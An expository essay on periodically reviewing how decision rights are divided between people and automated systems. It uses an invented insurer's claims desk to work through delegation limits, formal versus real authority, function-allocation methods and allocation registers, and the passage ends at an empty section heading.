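# Periodic Review of the Division of Decision Rights Between People and Automated Systems

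## What decision rights are and how people and machines share them

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a given kind of question, including the authority to approve, veto or reverse somebody else's answer. Organisations have always divided these rights among people. A branch manager, for example, may grant loans up to a certain sum, while larger requests go to head office. Many organisations now also give some decision rights to automated systems. A bank's software blocks a suspicious card payment, or an airline's software sets a fare, without an employee looking at the case first. An allocation is the division of decision rights between people and automated systems for a defined set of decisions. Systems, staff, costs and laws change, so an allocation that suited an organisation when managers adopted it may not suit it three years later. Periodic review means reconsidering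 the allocation at intervals and settling again who should decide.

The theory of decision rights comes from the study of firms. Jensen and Meckling, in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, argue that because some knowledge is hard to pass on, it is efficient to give the decision right to whoever already has it. But that person may use the right for private ends, so the firm also needs a system of control. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this literature largely predates modern AI and did not consider firms in which a learning machine makes some of the decisions. Newer research has only partly filled this gap. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centred technology at work and found 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

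### A claims desk

As an example, an invented insurer's claims desk handles 100,000 claims a year. An automated system settles on its own the 60,000 claims under $500. For the 40,000 larger claims, the system recommends an outcome, and a clerk approves or changes it. The $500 line is the desk's delegation limit, the claim size below which the system decides alone. The insurer chose it by weighing handling costs against the cost of mistakes. A claim costs $1 to handle when the system does the work and $12 when a clerk does.

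In 5% of cases, the system pays a claim that the policy does not cover, refuses one that it does cover, or gets the amount wrong. That amounts to 3,000 small claims settled wrongly each year and 2,000 wrong recommendations on the larger ones. How many of those 2,000 errors reach a customer depends on how often the clerks correct them. Clerks err in 3% of cases when they work from scratch, but that rate can't be used to estimate how many errors they miss when they start with a recommendation.

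Even at a desk as simple as this, different parties can hold different rights over the same decision. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat authority as specific to each action, so one party may propose, another approve, and a third stop the work or escalate it. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, had earlier divided decisions into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They found that organisations which separate ownership from management also separate ratification and monitoring from the other two steps. The desk follows that pattern on larger claims, where the system initiates and a clerk ratifies. On small claims the system initiates, ratifies and implements, so monitoring is the only check people still have.

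### Capability, authority, autonomy and accountability

People often confuse four concepts when they discuss automation. Capability is what a system can do, authority is what it may decide, autonomy is how far it acts without a person, and accountability concerns who answers for the result.

The $500 line limits the system's authority but not its capability. The system can work out a settlement for a $5,000 claim as readily as for a $400 one, and it does so 40,000 times a year, but the insurer treats the larger figure as a recommendation. Showing that the system is good enough does not establish that it should decide. Even if it is 95% accurate, the insurer still needs to know how much harm the remaining 5% does and whether the law allows a machine to settle the claim at all.

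The gap is dangerous when a system has more technical access than its authorisation allows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this can happen, and a written restriction works only when procedures and technical controls enforce it. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, recounts an example from earlier work on company policies: a treasurer may pay invoices but needs the department head's consent above $500. The payment software contains its own version of this rule, which may not match the policy document. The claims desk has the same problem if the system's login can release a payment of any size, because the delegation limit then exists only in writing.

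Authority is also distinct from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) defines authority by which decisions an agent may make and autonomy by how independently it makes them in practice. If a team leader had clerks glance at every small payment before it went out, the system would have less autonomy but the same authority. The system has no authority to settle larger claims, but it might still work on them with considerable autonomy, spending days collecting receipts and writing to repair shops without supervision.

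Trumpler and colleagues tested their autonomy score in a simulated beer distribution game, in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. They found only a weak link between autonomy and cost. More autonomy helped the firms nearer the source of supply and hurt those nearer the customer. They conclude that autonomy and capability are separate dimensions. One simulated game is weak evidence for such a general claim, and cost is a rough proxy for capability, but the result counts against assuming that a more autonomous system is a better one.

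People remain accountable even when a system has the authority to decide, because nobody can dismiss software or call it before a board. The insurer answers to its customers for all 100,000 outcomes, including the 60,000 that no employee saw. Within the insurer, a named person, the accountable owner, should answer for how decision rights are allocated and for the results.

### Formal and real authority

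A written allocation of decision rights records who has the right to decide, but it may not reliably show who actually decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard account of this difference, defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. For example, a clerk who signs whatever the system proposes has only formal authority.

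Aghion and Tirole derive the split from information. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a good project. With probability *E* the superior learns what every project is worth, and a higher *E* costs her more effort. With probability *e* the subordinate learns the same. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate has the information, she accepts his suggestion, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither has the information, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

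*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − the cost of her effort.

The middle term covers the cases where she holds the right to decide but he makes the decision. It grows as *E* falls. Aghion and Tirole show that *E* falls when, for example, a superior has too many matters to oversee or too little time to look into each.

Here the clerk corresponds to the superior and the system to the subordinate. The system recommends a decision on every claim, so its real authority over the larger claims depends almost entirely on how many of them the clerks look into. If the clerks had time for only half of the 40,000 larger claims, the system would control the outcome of the other 20,000 as well as the 60,000 it settles alone. It would then control 80,000 claims in all, while the written allocation would still show 60,000.

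The model also explains why rubber-stamping isn't always laziness. An uninformed superior who overrules her subordinate is guessing, and will probably do worse than he did. Similarly, a clerk with a long queue and no time to open the file does better to accept a recommendation that is right 95% of the time. This is sensible for each claim, but over a year it means the insurer pays for a check that nobody carries out.

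The analogy has limits. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate prefers to admit ignorance when he has learned nothing, whereas the claims system recommends an outcome on all 40,000 larger claims, including the 2,000 it gets wrong. Their main argument for handing over formal authority is that a subordinate tries harder once nobody can overrule him, but software has no such motive. Delegating to software instead puts the clerk's effort at risk. Espinal Maya cites a later model in which a firm may refuse to delegate to an AI system that performs better than its staff, because delegation would weaken the staff's reason to invest in their own judgement. His own use of Aghion and Tirole's terms is less convincing, because he links the machine's superior information with formal authority and the worker's feel for context with real authority. In their 1997 paper, information gives real authority to whichever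 party has it.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the clerk would regain real authority only if she could inspect the relevant evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it upwards. Otherwise, her approval risks becoming a formality, and she may take the blame for outcomes she had no means of controlling. They add that explanations and confidence scores, a common remedy, have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together.

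Small procedural details can also affect who decides in practice. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that recommends how to share out work. In one version, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, the recommendation is the default and employees must justify any departure from it. The claims desk could move from the first version to the second if its screen were changed so that approving a recommendation took one click and changing it required a written explanation. The clerk would keep her formal right, but using it would take her several minutes. Shariff proposes a score for the gap between documented authority and authority in practice, though he has not yet tested the method. This gap can widen through drift, in which the person or system that actually decides changes without approval from anyone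 with authority.

### Four arrangements

Most allocations combine four basic arrangements. A person may decide with the system's advice, or the system may act after a person approves, act while a person watches and can intervene, or act alone. Engineers and lawyers often use different terms, describing the human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions in which a person in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, a person on the loop supervises and steps in when necessary, and a system with its human out of the loop runs without direct intervention. The paper also lists "human in command", for people who determine how the system works at a high level and may never see a single case.

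Chiodo and colleagues think these labels hide the most important difference, which is what the person can contribute to the answer. They use the mathematics of computation to sort arrangements by that contribution. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only halt the machine or let it proceed. In "endpoint action" the machine does its part, then the person supplies the final answer. In "involved interaction" the two pass the work back and forth, and the person's answers shape what the machine does next. In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route is a trivial monitor, one who picks from several routes takes an endpoint action, and one who works through the destination, the stops and the type of road with the planner is in an involved interaction.

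By this test, the power to approve can be weaker than it sounds. The desk's clerks can change a recommendation as well as approve it, so they supply the final answer. If the screen offered only "approve" and "reject", they would be trivial monitors, and a clerk who saw that a $2,000 offer should have been $2,600 could only block it. Chiodo and colleagues grant that the power to halt a machine is still an important safeguard. But it works better for a machine tool, where halting leaves the workpiece as it was, than for a claim, where halting leaves the customer without money.

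Claims under $500 fall under the last arrangement, in which the system acts alone. The insurer could move them to the third by holding each payment for a day while a supervisor looked through the list. The delegation limit would stay at $500, but the system would have less autonomy below it.

### Four stages of one decision

An arrangement describes a decision as a whole, but most decisions have parts. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, from full human control to full automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead distinguishes four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out.

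| Stage | Claims under $500 | Larger claims |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system reads the form, the policy and the receipts | The system does the same; a clerk may ask the customer for more |
| Analysing it | The system checks the cover and estimates the loss | The system does the same; a clerk may redo the estimate |
| Selecting an outcome | The system selects | The system recommends; a clerk approves or changes |
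| Carrying it out | The system pays or sends a refusal | The system does so once a clerk has approved |

The two kinds of claim differ most in the third row. On larger claims the clerk makes the choice, but the system does nearly all the work of the other stages, including gathering and ordering the material the clerk uses. Zheng and colleagues observe that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives appear can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. An insurer that wanted to give its clerks more say could therefore change the first row rather than the third, for instance by showing clerks the customer's own account of the accident before the system's summary.

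The four stages describe an allocation well, but their value for predicting how people will behave is more doubtful. Jamieson and Skraaning, writing on human factors in reply to David Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions have often failed to match observation. The table shows where a clerk could step in, but only observing her at work can show how often she does.

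### What a review asks

A review of an allocation differs from an audit of the system's accuracy. An auditor samples claims, works out the right outcome for each and counts the system's mistakes. The resulting error rate, 5% on this desk, measures the system's capability. In a review, the insurer asks who should decide each kind of claim. To answer that, it needs the 5%, the clerks' 3%, the $1 and the $12, the harm a wrong outcome does to a customer, the legal position, and some evidence of whether the clerks use the authority they hold.

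The two exercises can give opposite impressions. Suppose the auditor reports a 5% error rate two years running, but the clerks' workload has grown so much that they have stopped opening files. The audit shows no problem because the recommendations are as good as before. But the allocation has failed, because the insurer intended people to decide the larger claims and they no longer do. Or suppose the system's error rate falls below the clerks' 3%. The audit result is good, but the insurer still has to decide whether to raise the $500 limit, keep it, or keep it and change what the clerks do above it.

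Espinal Maya sketches two manufacturers that buy the same AI tools. In the first, supervisors receive the recommendations and pass instructions down. In the second, operators may override the system, and every quarter the firm reconsiders how to split tasks between people and the system according to what each does comparatively well. The second firm does better, but it also has clearer interfaces and a way for workers' feedback to improve the system, so the sketch cannot show what the quarterly review contributes.

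Whoever carries out a review needs the power to act on it. Zheng and colleagues treat reassigning work and changing an authorisation rule as actions that, like any other, somebody must have the authority to take. The claims desk must therefore assign the right to move the $500 limit, as well as the rights to decide small and large claims.

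## Making and recording the first assignment

When managers first divide decisions between people and machines, they also create the record that reviewers will later use to judge the division. The insurer has to split the work into separate decisions, state why a person or a machine should make each one, set the delegation limit, and enter the result in an allocation register. The register records who may decide what, on what grounds, within which limits and until when.

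### Splitting the work into decisions

"Handling claims" is too broad a unit to assign. A clerk who handles claims settles them, asks customers for missing receipts, refers suspicious cases to investigators and explains refusals over the telephone. A system may do some of these tasks well and others badly. For this reason, *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work AI agents could take over, rates tasks instead of occupations. It cites earlier studies in which estimates of an occupation's automation risk fell substantially once researchers allowed for the variety of tasks within it. But its raters judge only capability, without considering what employers do or what the law allows.

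Zheng and colleagues advise splitting decisions finely enough to keep the consequential judgements separate. On the claims desk, reading a receipt doesn't need its own entry, because it settles nothing. Whether to separate paying from refusing is a harder question. The desk treats them as one decision, but a wrong payment costs the insurer money and a wrong refusal costs the customer money, so an insurer that minded one error more than the other could assign them separately.

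Each decision then needs a reason for its assignment. *Human Tool* (2026), a framework in which an AI system breaks a task into steps and calls on people for some of them, gives three grounds for using a person: capability, information and authority. A clerk may be better than the system at judging whether a photograph shows storm damage or old rot. She may learn something from the repair shop that the system cannot find out. Or the insurer may want a person to answer for the decision, however well the system performs. An entry should state which ground applies, because better software can remove the need for the clerk's skill without removing the need for her authority.

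In *Human Tool*, the AI system chooses whether a person or the machine takes each step. An insurer that copied this would give the system the right to assign each step, which is much more authority than the right to settle small claims.

### Fitts's list and the objection to it

The oldest method of assignment compares what people and machines do well. It comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the method's later nickname, MABA-MABA, to the initials of "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At".

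Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022) reproduce the list in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*. The human column contains detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. The machine column contains responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

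Kovesdi and colleagues collect the main criticisms of the list. People and machines often share a function, so having to choose one or the other is a false choice. The right assignment also depends on circumstances that a general list can't contain. Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. The entries are also old, and few people today would say that a clerk stores information long term better than a database does. Even so, Kovesdi and colleagues report that specialists still regard the list as a useful starting point.

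Assigning work by ability gives the claims desk a sensible starting point, where the system handles routine settlements and a clerk handles unusual cases. But it doesn't help with the $500 limit, because a $400 claim and a $4,000 claim require much the same abilities and differ mainly in how much a mistake costs.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the whole approach. Lists of this type assume substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

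*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats people who take part in automated decisions, gives an example of poor interaction between people and a machine. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without knowing it. A display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. A list of who does what would have recorded only that people were steering.

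The objection applies to the clerks' 3% error rate, which describes how often they err when estimating settlements, not when checking them. The practical lesson is to measure people's performance in the arrangement they will work in. But Dekker and Woods's objection doesn't remove the need to choose. However well the clerk and the system cooperate, somebody must still decide whether a $400 payment waits for her approval.

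### The nuclear regulator's method

Nuclear engineers have turned the comparison of people and machines into a procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, third revision, 2012) to check how the designers of a power plant divide its work between operators and automatic systems.

Designers begin with the plant's goals, which are to protect the public and to generate power. They identify the functions that serve each goal and break these down until they reach a particular piece of equipment, item of software or human action. For each high-level function they specify, among other things, which conditions show that the plant needs it and which readings show that it is working. They then choose one of five levels of automation:

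- **Manual control.** Operators do everything.
- **Shared operation.** Automation does some parts of the function and operators do the rest.
- **Operation by consent.** Automation takes over when operators direct it to, under their close supervision.
- **Operation by exception.** Automation runs by itself except in predefined situations that require a person to act.
- **Fully automatic.** Automation does everything.

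Designers must give a technical basis for every choice. They can justify automating a function that requires a very fast response, constant repetition or great precision. If the plant must respond within seconds of a pump failing, for instance, operators are unlikely to notice and act in time. Designers can justify giving a function to people if it requires human knowledge and judgement, or to keep operators alert and aware of the plant's condition in case they have to take over.

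A 1983 NRC guide, NUREG/CR-3331, puts these considerations in order. As Kovesdi and colleagues describe it, the analyst first establishes whether law, regulation or technical feasibility already settles the matter. If not, the analyst rates how well a person and a machine would each perform the function and plots the two ratings against each other. If one would be excellent and the other poor, the function must go to the excellent one. If both would be poor, neither assignment is acceptable. If both would be good, there is a case for preferring the better one, though either is acceptable in a middle band of the plot.

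An insurer could adopt two of the NRC's requirements without change. Designers must count the functions that people perform directly and also their duties to monitor automatic functions, notice failures and take manual control. They must also add up everything assigned to people, because the total may be too much even when each assignment is reasonable. For example, claims clerks who could manage to approve 40,000 larger claims might have too much work if they also had to monitor 60,000 small ones and be ready to take those back.

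The method has weaknesses too. Kovesdi and colleagues, who tried an updated version on a digital upgrade at a working plant, criticize the existing guidance for assuming that designers start from scratch, concentrating on safety, having been used little in practice in the United States, and not explicitly covering teams. The first criticism also applies to most insurers, which, like most existing plants, already have staff and software in place. The guidance also names cost as a factor without explaining how to weigh it against the others. Researchers are now working on a revision. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), a conference paper, starts from the current definition, under which a function may be assigned to personnel, automation or a combination of the two.

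### Ambiguity and risk

Business researchers have proposed quicker methods. The Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT CISR) sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open, and risk is how much damage a wrong answer does and how hard it is to reverse. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026) combines the two into four types of decision and gives examples from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company.

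| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a human owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set guardrails, monitor, and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI produces options; people evaluate and revise them | Generating campaign ideas |
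| Strategic | High | High | People lead; AI analyses and recommends | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

MIT CISR also divides each decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the outcome. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues end when the decision is carried out, so they don't include learning. For a consequential decision, a named risk owner learns from the outcome and has the authority to change the system.

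Claims under $500 are routine in this scheme. Larger claims are no more ambiguous but carry more risk, so they are consequential. For consequential decisions, MIT CISR recommends guardrails and the management of exceptions, which is less strict than the desk's practice of having a clerk approve every one. A manager could therefore cite the matrix to justify letting the system settle a $5,000 claim. Another manager could call the same claim ambiguous, because two assessors might value the damage differently, and assign it to people. Neither axis has a scale to settle the argument. One NZ's leaders partly avoided this problem by adopting a fixed constraint that the company could never get a customer's price wrong.

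The evidence for the matrix is 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The researchers don't compare companies that divided decisions this way with others that didn't, so the matrix is more useful as a common vocabulary than as proof that the recommended divisions work.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, uses four properties to set the level of autonomy for a task: how well defined the task is, how easily somebody can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on this type of task. The performance rating can improve only through evidence from the system's work at lower levels of autonomy. A system new to a task starts as "unproven", whatever its general abilities. Handling claims is a well-defined task, and somebody can verify the output with some effort. If the system's record counts as "established", *HAIF* puts a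 task with moderate external costs on the second of four tiers of autonomy and one with serious financial consequences on the lowest. Even a small claim would not qualify for the upper tiers, because an error in it reaches a customer. *HAIF* is thus stricter than MIT CISR about the same work.

### Deriving the limit

To get from categories to a figure, the insurer compares expected costs. Let *c*ₘ and *c*ₕ be the costs of handling a claim by machine and by a human, *e*ₘ and *e*ₕ their error rates, and *L* the loss from one error. A claim costs *c*ₘ + *e*ₘ × *L* on average if the machine decides it. The machine should decide when this is less than the human's cost:

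*c*ₘ + *e*ₘ × *L* < *c*ₕ + *e*ₕ × *L*

Moving the terms that contain *L* to one side gives

(*e*ₘ − *e*ₕ) × *L* < *c*ₕ − *c*ₘ.

If the machine errs more often than the human, both sides can be divided by the difference in error rates:

*L* < (*c*ₕ − *c*ₘ) / (*e*ₘ − *e*ₕ)

The right-hand side is the largest loss per mistake at which the machine's savings on handling still cover the cost of its extra mistakes. On the claims desk, handling costs differ by $12 − $1 = $11 and error rates by 5% − 3% = 2 percentage points, so the limit is $11/0.02 = $550.

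A $200 claim costs an average of $11 if the system decides it ($1 for handling and $10 for errors) and $18 if a clerk does. A $2,000 claim costs $101 with the system and $72 with a clerk. The two costs are equal at $550, which the insurer rounded down to $500 to leave a margin. This margin costs the insurer at most $1 a claim, which is the system's advantage at $500.

If the machine is cheaper and errs no more often than the human, the left-hand side of the original inequality is smaller at every value of *L*. A manager who wants a limit then needs a reason other than cost.

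*Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) uses a rule of the same form in a mathematical model of future work. A person delegates a task only if the machine's utility is strictly greater than the human's. The model also assumes that delegated tasks never return to people. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but an insurer that planned on it would see no need for a fallback.

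The desk's break-even claim size of $550 depends on several assumptions. One is that the loss from an error equals the size of the claim, whoever bears it. The loss is smaller when the system only gets the amount wrong. If errors cost half the claim on average, the break-even size doubles to $1,100.

The result is also sensitive to the error rates, because the formula divides by the small difference between them. Suppose the insurer estimated the system's 5% error rate from a sample of 1,000 past claims. With the usual 95% margin for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.65% to 6.35%. Even if the clerks' 3% were exact, the limit could be anywhere from about $330 to $1,700.

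Dekker and Woods's objection leads to a further correction to the formula, which compares a machine working alone with a clerk working from scratch. But above the limit, the clerk starts from the machine's recommendation. The value of her check then depends on her catch rate, *k*, the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects. If she never spoils a correct one, the check saves an average of *k* × 0.05 × *L*. It costs an extra $11, so it pays for itself only when *L* is greater than 220/*k* dollars.

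A catch rate of 40% again gives a break-even point of $550. At that rate, clerks correct 800 of the 2,000 wrong recommendations and leave 1,200, the same 3% of 40,000 that they would get wrong working from scratch. At a catch rate of 20%, the break-even point rises to $1,100, and checking a $700 claim costs more than it saves. The insurer's limit therefore depends on a hidden assumption about how carefully its clerks check, which the register should state explicitly.

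### What the cost rule leaves out

An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are spread out or happen all at once. Because clerks differ, one clerk's misreading of a policy affects only her own queue, whereas a system applies the same misreading to every claim it fits. The cost rule treats 3,000 small errors the same whether they occur over a year or in one week, although that many in a week could overwhelm the staff who deal with complaints.

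Crootof and colleagues describe a case of this kind in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without any employee taking part, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them rarely checked, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to reply. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the reviewers contributed, and 44% is still a very high error rate. The system was so harmful because it could repeat one bad inference thousands of times before anybody looked. An insurer can guard against this by limiting how many claims the system may refuse in a day, as well as the size of each.

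The rule also measures every harm in dollars and assumes that money can repair it. A customer who needs her car to get to work may lose her job over a wrongly refused $400 repair, and the desk could not tell this from the size of the claim. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. Some governments have similar rules, such as Canada's impact levels for automated decisions. The desk could apply this idea by letting the system pay small claims alone but having a clerk confirm small refusals.

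The formula can also hide unfair treatment, because *e*ₘ is an average over all customers. The system could be wrong on 4% of claims from nine-tenths of customers and on 14% from the remaining tenth, perhaps because they write in a second language. The average would still be 5% and the formula's result $550. A clerk won't necessarily treat that tenth better. Crootof and colleagues point out that how much a person helps correct bias depends on how biased people and software each are in the given field. To find out whether a clerk would do better, the insurer needs the error rates of both the clerk and the system for each group.

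Finally, people may want to keep a decision even when a machine would make it more cheaply and at least as accurately. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each respondent was given nine tasks from a set of 45 and rated how much of each an AI system should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Travel averaged 2.40, and mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Only 15% of answers favoured handing over a task completely. In personal finance, the area closest to insurance, 17.0% of answers favoured complete automation and 18.7% favoured none.

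People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, and those who feared a less fulfilling life wanted it to do less. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. Wheeler and colleagues also emphasise that many people want AI to carry out a task while they keep some involvement or the final say. Their counts give weaker support for the final say. In the written answers, 66.2% described the AI as helping or collaborating, but only 8.8% explicitly reserved a power to review, approve or override. Respondents who wanted no AI were not shown this question.

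People seem to want to keep control more strongly at work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) rates human involvement on five levels, from tasks an agent handles alone to those that require a person's continuous involvement. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary of the results, workers in 104 occupations wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary in nearly half of 844 tasks.

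Both surveys concern tasks that people would delegate themselves, whereas an insurance customer is subject to someone else's delegation. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite is closer to the customer's position. It found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, but they cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or aggregated by a third party. The insurer would do better to ask its own customers than to infer their views from these results. If they want a person to decide refusals, that is a reason for a human step, and the register should give their preference, not accuracy, as the reason.

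### Why the person is there

Crootof and colleagues find that lawmakers often require a person in an automated process without stating what the person should do there. They list nine possible roles. People may

1. correct errors, fit a general rule to an unusual case or counteract bias;
2. act as a backstop when the system fails;
3. give reasons for decisions;
4. protect the dignity of those affected;
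5. bear responsibility;
6. stand in as a sign that somebody has done something about the risks;
7. slow the process down;
8. keep a job that automation would otherwise remove;
9. help customers to use the system.

One person can fill several of these roles at once, and not all of them make decisions more accurate.

A person's role determines what power and information they need. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached its answer, but does not need the power to change that answer. If an organisation only wants someone to blame, that person's presence may be enough. This arrangement is objectionable, and recording the person's purpose makes it harder to conceal.

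A person's role also determines how to test her. Suppose the insurer adds a senior clerk who hears appeals from customers whose claims the system has refused. To test the clerks who approve larger claims, the insurer can put recommendations it knows are wrong (seeded errors) in their queue, count how many the clerks correct, and remove the rest before they do any harm. This test would reveal little about the appeals clerk, who sees only the cases that customers dispute. A reviewer would instead check whether customers can find her, whether she listens to their account, whether she can reverse the system's decision, and whether she explains her answer. She might uphold nine refusals in ten and still be doing her job well, if those nine were correct and the customers had a proper hearing.

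The stated reason for giving a person a role may not be the real one. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that the system needs them to catch its mistakes. Keeping people in work may be a good aim, but if an insurer records it as error correction and the clerks later catch few errors, it may wrongly conclude that they need retraining or redesigned screens, when it should openly debate whether the jobs are worth their cost.

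### The register entry

The NRC requires applicants to document their method, their final allocations and the technical basis for each. They must keep the analysis current until the plant closes, so that engineers can consult it when considering a modification. An allocation register serves the same purpose in an office. The table compares a full entry for the claims desk with the kind of vague entry that busy managers write.

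| Field | Full entry | Vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay a claim, and how much | Claims processing |
| Limit | The system decides alone under $500. From $500 it recommends, and a clerk approves or changes the outcome | The system handles simple claims |
| Purpose of the human step | To correct wrong recommendations before they reach the customer | Human oversight |
| Evidence | On 1,000 past claims the system got 50 wrong (5%) and clerks working from scratch got 30 wrong (3%). Handling costs $1 by system and $12 by clerk | The system performed well in testing |
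| Assumptions | An error costs the full value of the claim. The system errs equally often on small and large claims. Clerks catch about 40% of wrong recommendations (not yet measured) | None |
| Accountable owner | Ruth Hallam, head of claims | The claims team |
| Fallback | Clerks decide the small claims from scratch, about 5,000 a month, at an extra handling cost of $55,000 a month | Manual processing |
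| Expiry date | 31 December 2027 | Ongoing |

The appeals clerk would have her own entry because she makes a different decision for a different purpose. Whoever holds the right to change the $500 limit would also have one. Job titles can't replace these entries. Zheng and colleagues note that a role label such as "critic" describes what a participant should do but may not specify what the participant is allowed to decide, so a critic can find a fault but have no power to stop the work.

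The accountable owner should be a person who can act on the results. MIT CISR reports that One NZ puts no AI agent into use without a named business owner. For an agent that reconciled accounts, the chief financial officer was accountable and a finance specialist managed it day to day. The system's authority lapses on the expiry date unless somebody renews it. The sooner the assumptions behind the assignment may fail, the earlier that date should be.

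Suppose that a year later a reviewer finds that clerks change 1% of the system's recommendations on larger claims, or 400 out of 40,000. If the system still gets 2,000 wrong, she can work out from the full entry that the clerks catch at most 20% of its errors. This is half the assumed rate, so either the checking or the limit has to change. The vague entry contains nothing she can compare with the 1%. "Human oversight" could describe clerks who correct every error of an excellent system, clerks who open no files, or clerks whose real job is to telephone the customer.

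The other vague fields cause the reviewer similar problems. If the system has begun to settle $900 claims alone, she can't tell whether this is drift or such claims were always considered "simple". If she measures an error rate of 5%, she can't tell from "performed well in testing" whether the system has become worse. She can't ask the claims team why it chose the arrangement if the people who chose it have left. And because the system's authority is "ongoing", it continues even if nobody ever reviews it.

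## Why the best division changes over time

The claims desk's break-even claim size of $550 depends on two handling costs, two error rates and an assumption about what each error costs. Any of these can change after the insurer has filled in the register, so the $500 limit can become wrong even if it and the software stay the same.

The table shows the break-even point recalculated for each of five possible changes, taken separately. The last column shows whether the system or a clerk working from scratch would decide a $1,000 claim more cheaply, and at what cost.

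| Change | System's error rate | Clerks' error rate | Break-even claim | Cheaper way to decide a $1,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3% | $550 | Clerk, $42 |
| The system improves | 4% | 3% | $1,100 | System, $41 |
| Clerks lose practice | 5% | 4% | $1,100 | System, $51 |
| Clerks gain skill | 5% | 2% | $367 | Clerk, $32 |
| Harder cases arrive | 7% | 3% | $275 | Clerk, $42 |
| Each error costs an extra $200 | 5% | 3% | $350 | Clerk, $48 |

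### Changes in cases, costs and law

A system's error rate can rise even if its software stays the same. Suppose again that the system errs on 4% of claims from nine-tenths of customers and 14% from the remaining tenth, for an average of 5%. If the insurer attracts more customers like those in the second group, and that group grows to three-tenths of the total, the average rises to 7%. The break-even point falls to $275, and claims between $275 and $500 should go back to clerks. This assumes that clerks find the new claims no harder than the old ones. If the clerks' error rate also rose, from 3% to 5%, the break-even point would return to $550, although the desk would be making far more mistakes than before.

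The supplier may also change the system. An update can lower the error rate on most claims but raise it on a few types, so an insurer that installs one doesn't know whether its 5% figure still holds.

Errors can become more expensive without becoming more frequent. If the insurer begins to pay $200 in compensation for every wrong decision, a mistake on a $350 claim costs $550, and the break-even claim falls to $350. Inflation changes the break-even point more slowly. If wages, software fees and repair bills all rise by 20%, it rises to $660 while the written limit stays at $500. A repair that used to cost $450 now costs $540 and goes to a clerk, though nobody decided that clerks should handle such repairs.

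A change in the law can override the calculation. Suppose a new statute lets a system pay claims but requires a person to decide every refusal. The break-even point would still be $550, but the insurer would have to give small refusals to clerks while the system kept making small payments. A statute that only raised the fine for a wrong refusal would instead raise the cost of error in the formula. If the legislature later repealed the requirement for human decisions, the insurer could reconsider the clerks' role, provided the register listed the law as the reason for it.

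### Two explanations for the same limit

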